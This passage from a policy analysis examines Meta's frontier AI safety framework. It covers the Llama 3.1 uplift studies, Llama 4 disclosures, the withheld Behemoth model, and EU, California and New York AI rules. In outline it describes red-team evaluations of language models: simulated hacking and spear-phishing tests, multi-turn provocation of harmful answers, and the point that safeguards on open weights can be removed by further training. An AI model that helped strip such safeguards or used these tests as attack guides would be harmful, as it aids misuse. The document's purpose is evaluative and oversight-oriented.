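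This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Without any AI, only four of the 40 groups would have succeeded, so the industry together is responsible for ten of the 14 successes, but each company can show that its own model added only a few. Whether the comparison with existing models is acceptable depends on whether anyone tracks the total, and Meta's framework does not require Meta to track it.

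### Why Meta started from outcomes

Many companies name a capability, such as giving expert-level help with making a weapon, and add safeguards when a model acquires it. Meta gave several reasons for starting from the disasters it wants to prevent instead. Capabilities change quickly as the technology develops, but the disasters worth preventing stay much the same, so the thresholds should last longer. A capability can also be used for good or ill, and in Meta's view a rule based on capability alone would hold back models that pose no catastrophic risk. Finally, a short list of disasters lets a company concentrate its tests on the most urgent ones.

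Under a capability rule, a model with PhD-level knowledge of biology might require new safeguards because of that knowledge alone. Under Meta's rule, the decision also depends on whether the knowledge would help a small cell carry out the work in a real laboratory. If it would not, Meta can release the model. Meta's test is better because knowledge does not guarantee practical success. It also tends to permit more releases, which suits a company that wants to publish its models.

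Others saw merit in outcome-based thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum described them as a way to link a model to the eventual harm. However, it noted that capability thresholds were more common in biosafety and saw considerable value in them as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Meta's framework connected capabilities with their possible effects in the world, at least in outline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many companies' frameworks did not do so explicitly.

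The weakness of a rule based on outcomes is measurement. Testers can't let volunteers make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use harmless substitutes and estimate the rest. Meta acknowledged that no fixed set of metrics could show when a model was good enough at the enabling capabilities, and that experts would have to deliberate. The rule therefore relies on much the same tests as a rule based on capabilities, plus expert judgement. Experts may correct for a test that exaggerates the danger, but they may also explain away one that doesn't.

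### How outsiders graded it

METR had recorded only which elements each framework contained, while Stelling and colleagues also tried to measure how strong those elements were. They wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The team read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers.

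The table gives their scores for the Forum's six members, with the median for all 12 companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% |
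| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

All the scores are low, partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's immaturity does not fully explain the low scores.

Meta came fourth of the 12, behind G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Its outcome-based approach helped it get the highest scores for modelling how risks could lead to harm (41 per cent) and for describing in words the harm it would not tolerate (75 per cent). It also shared the top score for a policy of halting development (50 per cent), because it clearly promised to stop if mitigations failed. The researchers noted that the "uniquely enable" condition narrowed this promise.

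Meta scored lower on the criteria covering what it would do about a dangerous model. It got 75 per cent for setting out who may have access at each risk level, but only 10 per cent for describing its security measures. Amazon, which gave almost three pages of technical detail, scored 74 per cent for its security measures. Meta also got 10 per cent for defining what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, because it referred to "moderate levels" of risk without making clear what those were. This affects its central promise about weights, since Meta may publish a high-risk model only after reducing its risk to moderate.

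Meta promised to test how well its safeguards stood up to attack, but Stelling and colleagues pointed out that the promise covered only models it was not considering for external release. For an open-weight developer, these tests matter more for the models it releases, because outsiders will attack those models' safeguards on their own computers with unlimited time, while a model kept inside the company faces far fewer attackers.

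Meta scored 15 per cent on governance, below the median of 20. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies, not named in the researchers' summary, scored zero for involving internal auditors. Independent oversight was weak at nearly all the companies. It would have been particularly useful at Meta, where the leadership team decides what so many of the framework's terms mean.

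Other graders rated Meta below Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on a wide range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, Stelling and colleagues report. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also put Meta lower. These graders counted things such as safety research and the documents that accompany models. SaferAI looked only at the written promises and put Meta slightly ahead, because Google DeepMind more often wrote that it "may" do something. Both results can be right, since Meta had made somewhat firmer promises than Google DeepMind but had less safety work to show.

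A good score for a framework is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written and could not check whether the companies followed it. They cited xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. They did not grade whether thresholds were set at the right level. Meta got credit for precisely describing its threshold, an attack on a fully protected corporate network, and would have got it even if a model that could cripple less careful companies fell below that threshold.

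## Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, released before and after the Framework

Meta released Llama 3.1 two months after it signed the Seoul commitments, and Llama 4 two months after it published the 2025 Framework. If the Framework changed how Meta tested its models or explained its decisions, the documents for the two releases should show it.

Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model, known as 405B for its 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024, the same day as Zuckerberg's essay on open source. Meta did not yet have thresholds, which it had until February 2025 to publish, but it had run two uplift studies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper on the model family, describes both.

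### The cyberattack study

Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, the practice of breaking into systems, usually to find their weaknesses. The others had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each volunteer attempted two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty. In the first they could use the internet but no language model, and in the second they could also use Llama 3.1 405B.

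*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's separate paper on cyber risks, gave more detail. Each challenge lasted an hour. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed (scanning the network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and gaining greater control of the machine) and timed each phase.

With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. No novice finished every phase of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

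This is reasonable evidence that the model did not turn beginners into capable hackers within an hour, but much weaker evidence that it gave no help. The researchers acknowledged that people's results varied so widely that the study could detect only large effects. For example, if 10 people succeeded in one group of 31 and 15 succeeded in a separate group of 31, the second group's success rate would be 50% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Researchers would normally call that result "not significant".

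Meta later used the word "significant" in the framework, where a model is high-risk if it gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario. There the word presumably means large enough to matter, whereas in the 2024 study it meant unlikely to be due to chance. A company that confused the two meanings could make a model look safer by testing fewer people, since small studies rarely reach statistical significance.

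The order of the challenges caused another problem. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their results in the second hour, which would exaggerate the model's help. Other factors would make its help look smaller. Some volunteers had less time in the second stage because it ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. Wan and colleagues listed all of these factors. If half the volunteers had used the model first, the researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

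### Hacking without a human

Meta also tested whether its models could carry out a ransomware attack alone. The researchers gave them control of one virtual computer and had them attack another with known flaws. The models found open ports and sometimes identified vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

Wan and colleagues noted that they had not tried advanced prompting, and that people who put more work into prompts, further training or connecting the model to other tools might get better results. This is a serious gap in tests of an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further on hacking.

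The test of spear phishing, or sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim, came closer to what an attacker could do. Meta used a version of Llama 3.1 405B without the usual safety training, so refusals would not hide its abilities. Another language model simulated the victims. Four people graded a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 2.62, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

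From these scores, the researchers concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. Meta was therefore using two baselines in 2024, search engines in the uplift study and competing models in the phishing test. The second is more lenient, for the same reasons that the framework's baseline is lenient.

To reduce misuse, Meta mainly recommended Llama Guard 3, a filter it released with the models. Cloud companies that host Llama could use the filter to detect and block requests for help with attacks, but attackers running their own copies could leave it out.

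### The chemical and biological weapons study

In the other uplift study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover obtaining the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, with either 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, which could search the web, run code and look things up in hundreds of relevant scientific papers preloaded by the researchers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then graded the plans on criteria including scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. To reduce individual bias, they used a Delphi process, comparing and revising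 their judgements over several rounds.

The teams with Llama did not score significantly better than the control teams overall, with either model, or in the chemical or biological scenarios alone. After discussing the results with experts, Meta's researchers judged that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks.

In some ways, this study's result is more convincing than the cyber one. The teams had more time, and giving them a library of scientific papers made the model more useful than a plain chatbot. The comparison was also stricter than the one Meta later wrote into its framework, because the control teams had no language model.

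But Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the size of the differences. Its researchers wrote that a preliminary study had shown the sample was large enough, but readers cannot tell how small an effect the main study could have detected. A model might also improve a plan without helping anyone carry it out in a laboratory, or help little with the plan but a lot with an experiment that keeps failing. The researchers' account does not mention removing the models' safety training for this study. If the models refused some requests, the results may understate what someone could get from a modified copy.

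### How the results fed the decision to release

The low-risk judgement on chemical and biological weapons was explicitly about releasing the models, so the study was at least part of Meta's case for publishing the weights. Wan and colleagues concluded that the cyberattack risks were comparable to those of other leading models, open and closed, and published their conclusions on the day of the release.

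It is unclear whether any result would have stopped the release. Meta had not announced in advance how much uplift would be too much, and its researchers did not say who made the final decision. If the studies had found a large uplift, the researchers might have recommended keeping the model closed or adding more filters. The studies found little, so Meta did not have to choose between these options.

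Meta's human graders rated Llama 3.1 405B about level with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. If that is right, many people already had access to a model of similar ability, though only through OpenAI's filtered service. Publishing Llama's weights gave people a model of that ability that they could modify.

### What Meta published about Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion, on 5 April 2025. Each uses only 17 billion parameters at a time. Maverick was clearly stronger than Llama 3.1 405B on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, on which it scored 69.8 per cent against 49 per cent. The 2024 studies therefore could not show that Maverick was safe.

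Meta listed three "critical risk" areas in the model card for Llama 4: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks. Under the first heading, it described an assessment of chemical and biological weapons only. The tests therefore covered both subjects in the 2025 Framework, which are cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. It also tested whether the models would break its content rules about such weapons. It did not describe the tests or report the results.

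Meta gave more detail on how it tested for cyberattack risks. It identified the abilities a model would need to automate attacks or make human attackers faster and more skilled, then set challenges to test Llama 4 and similar models for them. It published no scores from these challenges either, but it stated one conclusion: "Llama 4 models do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes." Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, quotes this sentence from the model card in its *Meta Transparency Report*. The sentence is missing from the otherwise similar text on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page, last updated in July 2025, so Meta may have added it to the card later.

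The announcement contained even less about these risks. The safeguards section of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes filtering the training data, training the models to follow Meta's policies, and testing them with GOAT, a system that simulates a moderately skilled person trying to provoke harmful answers over several messages. Meta did not say whether the filtering removed material on weapons. The section's only figures concern political bias. For example, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on contested political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3.

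### Could outsiders tell that Meta had applied its framework?

Someone at Meta had probably read the framework and followed at least part of it for Llama 4. The best evidence is the cyber paragraph in the model card, where Meta used the framework's vocabulary ("threat modeling", "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes") and its method of working backwards from an attack to the abilities required.

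Meta did not name the framework in Llama 4's model card or give the models a risk level. Outsiders had to infer the level from the release, since the framework allows Meta to publish only models with moderate risk. Meta's one published conclusion, that Llama 4 could not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, would rule out critical risk but not high risk, and the framework bars the release of a high-risk model until Meta has reduced the risk. To show that it had followed its own rule, Meta needed to report how much uplift Llama 4 gave, and it did not.

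Meta could also have argued that the framework did not apply, because it covered only frontier models. In the announcement, Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it compared its larger Behemoth model with stronger competitors, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Scout and Maverick may therefore not have counted as frontier models. Meta did not say whether it considered them covered.

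Stanford CRFM reached a similar verdict with a stricter checklist. Twelve of its indicators cover risks, safeguards and release decisions. Meta scored on two of them, for listing the risks it considered and for publishing risk thresholds in its 2025 Framework. It scored nothing for publishing risk results, naming outside testers, describing safeguards in enough detail or showing that they worked. These scores measure disclosure, so Meta could have scored this low even if it ran good tests.

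Meta also did not publish a paper for Llama 4 like the one for Llama 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no preprint for Llama 4, only web pages and the model card.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 July 2024 | 5 April 2025 |
| Meta's framework | None yet | 2025 Framework |
| Framework risks tested | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
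| Human uplift studies | One for each risk | None described |
| Comparison | People with internet access but no language model; other models in some cyber tests | Similar models for cyberattacks; not stated for weapons |
| Published results | Detailed for cyberattacks; a summary without scores for weapons | One sentence on cyberattacks; nothing on weapons |
| Risk level | None, since Meta had not defined any | Not stated |
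| Stated limits of the tests | Listed in detail for cyberattacks | A general warning that tests cannot cover every scenario |

To check a release against Meta's promises, outsiders need both the evidence and the rule Meta applied to it. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, they could read much of the evidence but did not know the rule. Meta had published the rule in its Framework by the time it released Llama 4 in 2025, but outsiders saw almost none of the evidence for that release.

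Meta may have run studies for Llama 4 similar to those for Llama 3.1 but published less about them, perhaps because detailed results on weapons could help someone misuse a model. That would not explain why it left out cyber scores, which it had published for Llama 3.1, or a risk level, which would not have helped an attacker. Meta may also have decided that two efficient, mid-sized models did not need the expensive studies it had run for its largest one. Or the team may have been in a hurry. Mobile World Live, a mobile industry news site, cited reports that Meta had already rescheduled the launch twice, partly because Llama 4 was doing poorly on reasoning and maths.

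Two releases are not enough to show what effect the framework had. It may have improved discussion inside Meta in ways that did not reach the model card. But the comparison does show that a company with a published framework does not automatically publish better evidence. The framework did not commit Meta to reporting a model's rating, so Meta did not violate it by leaving the rating out. The Seoul commitments did ask companies to report publicly on how they were carrying out their promises, and a model card that does not mention the framework does that poorly. In April 2026 Meta introduced reports meant to show how its models met the framework's standards.

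Open weights gave outsiders another way to check Llama 4, though only after its release. Meta had published the automated parts of its 2024 cyber tests, so anyone could run them on the model.

Both generations are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These findings of low risk therefore do not apply to current models.

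### Behemoth, announced but not released

Meta previewed a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, when it released Scout and Maverick. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths tests. Of the three Llama 4 models, Behemoth most clearly fell under the framework. If Meta had kept it private because of the framework's test results, that would be good evidence that the framework mattered.

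Meta said in April 2025 that it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was still training. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had planned to release it in April, at its first conference for Llama developers, then postponed it to June, and then to autumn or later. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

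The reported reasons for postponing Behemoth were about performance, and none was about safety. Engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and according to Capital Brief, a business news site, people inside Meta questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a public release. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) also reported a worry that Behemoth would not live up to Meta's earlier claims. All of this came from unnamed sources, but the accounts are consistent.

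Other companies were having similar trouble with very large models. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was behind schedule and that Anthropic had not yet released Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model it had said it was developing. This makes it more plausible that Behemoth's delay had ordinary technical causes.

Meta could have had a safety concern about Behemoth that no one leaked. Saying that its framework required it to hold the model back would have given Meta a flattering explanation for an embarrassing delay and strong evidence against critics who thought the framework was empty, but Meta did not say this. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information about the models, still described Behemoth only as a preview.

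Meta's withholding of Behemoth shows that it would hold back a flagship open model that was disappointing, but not that it would hold back a dangerous one. A weak model wins few developers and damages the company's reputation, so Meta gave up little by withholding it. A dangerous model would probably be impressive and much harder to hold back.

Meta kept Behemoth private, but some of its abilities became public through Maverick, which anyone could download. Meta distilled Maverick partly from Behemoth and credited this with substantial improvements in quality. The framework covers models during development as well as at release, so Meta should have assessed Behemoth if it was as capable as the company claimed. Meta has not published a risk level for Behemoth either.

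## The EU code Meta refused and the laws that apply to it

Meta made voluntary promises about AI in Washington, Seoul and New Delhi, none of which carried a legal penalty. It twice declined to sign voluntary EU schemes. The EU had designed these schemes to prepare companies for the AI Act, a law that entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages.

### Two refusals in Brussels

In September 2024 more than 100 companies signed the AI Pact. According to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), signatories volunteered to start applying the principles of the EU AI Act before it required them to. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* lists the core pledges as working towards compliance, identifying systems that the Act might class as high-risk, and teaching staff about AI. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI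 signed, but Meta, Apple and Mistral did not. A Meta spokesperson did not rule out joining later.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much more demanding. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it with comments from developers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and the Code describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents this as less work and more legally certain than proving compliance in other ways.

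Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet 2025, Euronews). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that he also thought it would slow AI in Europe and hurt European companies. He did not say which measures went too far.

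By spring 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, leaving Meta the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that had not signed. Mistral had also signed, although it had earlier asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

### The Code's safety chapter and the Seoul commitments

The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Like the Seoul commitments, it has each company write a framework, set risk levels and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. The table compares the chapter with the commitments, using the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* for the Code. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

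| | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Defined duties | Each company chooses which severe risks to cover and sets its own thresholds | Each company must assess four named risks and set measurable risk tiers, with a safety margin |
| Outside scrutiny | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions, and the AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model |
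| Deadlines | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Finish the framework at least two weeks before release, report on the model by release, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days |
| Consequences | None in the text | None in the Code, but the Commission can fine companies that breach the Act |

The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. To follow the Code, Meta would have had to start assessing loss of control in 2025, several months before it added that risk to its own framework.

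The Code keeps the main weakness of the Seoul text, which is that companies choose their own tiers, but it limits that choice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to justify its tiers to the AI Office and to allow for the possibility that tests underestimate a model or that people get around its safeguards. Meta's high-risk level might not have passed as measurable, because it depended on "significant" uplift with no number attached.

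Meta could have signed the code and still published weights. A company's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes them, and does not apply to a model weaker than one already available for download. But the code requires safeguards to hold up against foreseeable attacks, including further training, given how the company plans to release the model. One suggested safeguard is to keep the weights private at first. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". An open-weight developer could not do this once the weights were public, so it would need a wider safety margin before release.

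The chapter's rules on outside testing would have changed Meta's practice most. Evaluators must have enough access for their tests, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests 20 working days is enough for most tests. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if an early search found no qualified evaluators. Nobody outside the company has a veto, but the AI Office sees the company's reasons for going ahead.

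The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, and a developer of open weights may learn of one late or never.

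### Did Meta object to overreach or to enforcement?

Kaplan's complaint about scope had some merit. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but its articles do not explicitly require outside evaluators. A lawyer could fairly argue that the Code made optional outside evaluation nearly mandatory. Mistral and other European companies also had doubts and had wanted more time.

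If Meta had objected mainly to the rules on copyright or documentation, it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. The other five Forum members evidently judged whatever uncertainty the Code created to be acceptable.

The less charitable reading, that Meta signs only what nobody can enforce, explains some of its choices but not all. Meta agreed to the White House commitments, the Forum's membership terms, the Seoul commitments and the New Delhi commitments, none of which can be enforced, but it stayed out of the AI Pact, which also carried no penalty. Refusing the Code did not exempt Meta from the AI Act. Meta gave up an easier way to prove compliance, and EU officials said that non-signatories might face closer scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025).

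Meta did accept voluntary oversight by an authority that can enforce the law when it launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, announced in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The regulator wanted to examine the technology and users' experience and feedback as the product developed. However, the scheme concerns personal data, and Meta agreed to it while launching a product in a large market, where it had good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

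The explanation that fits the record best is narrower. Meta accepts voluntary safety promises when it can decide what they mean, and it avoids endorsing the EU's rules, which it had criticised for some time. The Code would have let the AI Office question Meta's definitions of risk. This doesn't require bad faith, since a company can sincerely believe that its own experts would choose better rules than a regulator would.

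### When the AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk

The AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than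 three times the threshold.

The estimate is very different for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. For Llama 4 Maverick, only the 17 billion parameters in use at once count, so it would have reached the threshold only after training on about 98 trillion tokens. An efficient model can therefore be strong and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as posing a systemic risk if it judges the capabilities equivalent.

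The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for a company to contest the presumption.

A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission, then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Meta has these duties whether or not it signs the Code.

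### Why open weights do not exempt a frontier model

A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to give the AI Office and companies building on their models. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission (2025) restated in a draft of the Code. Publishing a model's details can replace some documentation, because anyone can look them up, but it doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous.

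Meta's licences have also often put it outside the exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, stresses that the licence has to be genuinely open-source. The Llama licences probably do not qualify because they restrict who can use the models and for what, but Muse Glimmer's probably does.

Constantin also wrote that Meta's decision on whether to publish Muse Wonder's weights would determine its obligations under the Act. That overstates the effect if Muse Wonder is as advanced as Meta claims. A month earlier, she had written about Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights Meta had not decided whether to publish. In that article, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), she explained that the exemption for open-weight models does not cover those with systemic risk. Meta could therefore publish a frontier model's weights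 and still have nearly the same obligations to the EU.

### What the Commission can enforce

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- order a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
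- fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the AI Office can require a company to take a model off the market. The maximum fine for Meta is 3 per cent of its revenue, or nearly $5 billion based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. Llama 4 therefore has until August 2027, while Muse Spark, released in April 2026, had no such grace period.

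In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. This law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model and of those built into very large online platforms. Meta's assistant in Facebook and Instagram fits both descriptions, so Meta deals with one regulator for the model and the product instead of 27 national ones.

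It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100. The Commission has at least sought more time to impose fines. Under an October draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

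The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed the copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they protected them from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

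Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was among them. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A request is a preliminary step and does not imply a breach. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine.

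Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, wrote that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Code applies to Meta indirectly, since Meta must explain how its own methods achieve what the Code requires of signatories.

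### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It does not set a level of acceptable risk or ban any model.

The act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta's revenue is far above that, and given what it has spent on its recent models, it has very probably crossed the computing threshold too.

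The framework must explain how the company defines and checks its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

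By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Meta published much less than this for Llama 4. Meta must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally, which matters if it withholds a model from the public but keeps using it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state will publish annual reports on incidents from 2027, but these will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders may learn little about any one company.

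A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish what the act requires, makes a false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

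New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) summarises it, and to report safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write more detailed rules, so the requirements could become stricter without a new law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation.

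### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose that Meta had rated a model high under its 2025 Framework, which bars release at that level, and published the weights anyway. In 2025 the likely cost was bad publicity. Under SB 53 the same decision would play out differently:

1. Meta must have a framework, so it cannot avoid the problem by withdrawing the document.
2. The framework must be public, so the attorney general can read the rule.
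3. Meta must publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model. If the summary hides the high rating, it may itself be a violation.
4. An employee who knows the rating and sees a serious danger can report it with legal protection.
5. The attorney general can sue and use Meta's own words as the standard. The state does not have to prove that the model hurt anyone, only that Meta did not do what it had written.

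Northgate, the invented developer, stood to gain only $20 million by publishing its weights instead of keeping them private. A single $1 million penalty would not change its decision. Lawsuits, internal documents that come out in court and angry customers might, and repeated violations would cost more. But SB 53 mostly makes the consequences of being caught worse. The EU's maximum fine would easily outweigh Northgate's gain.

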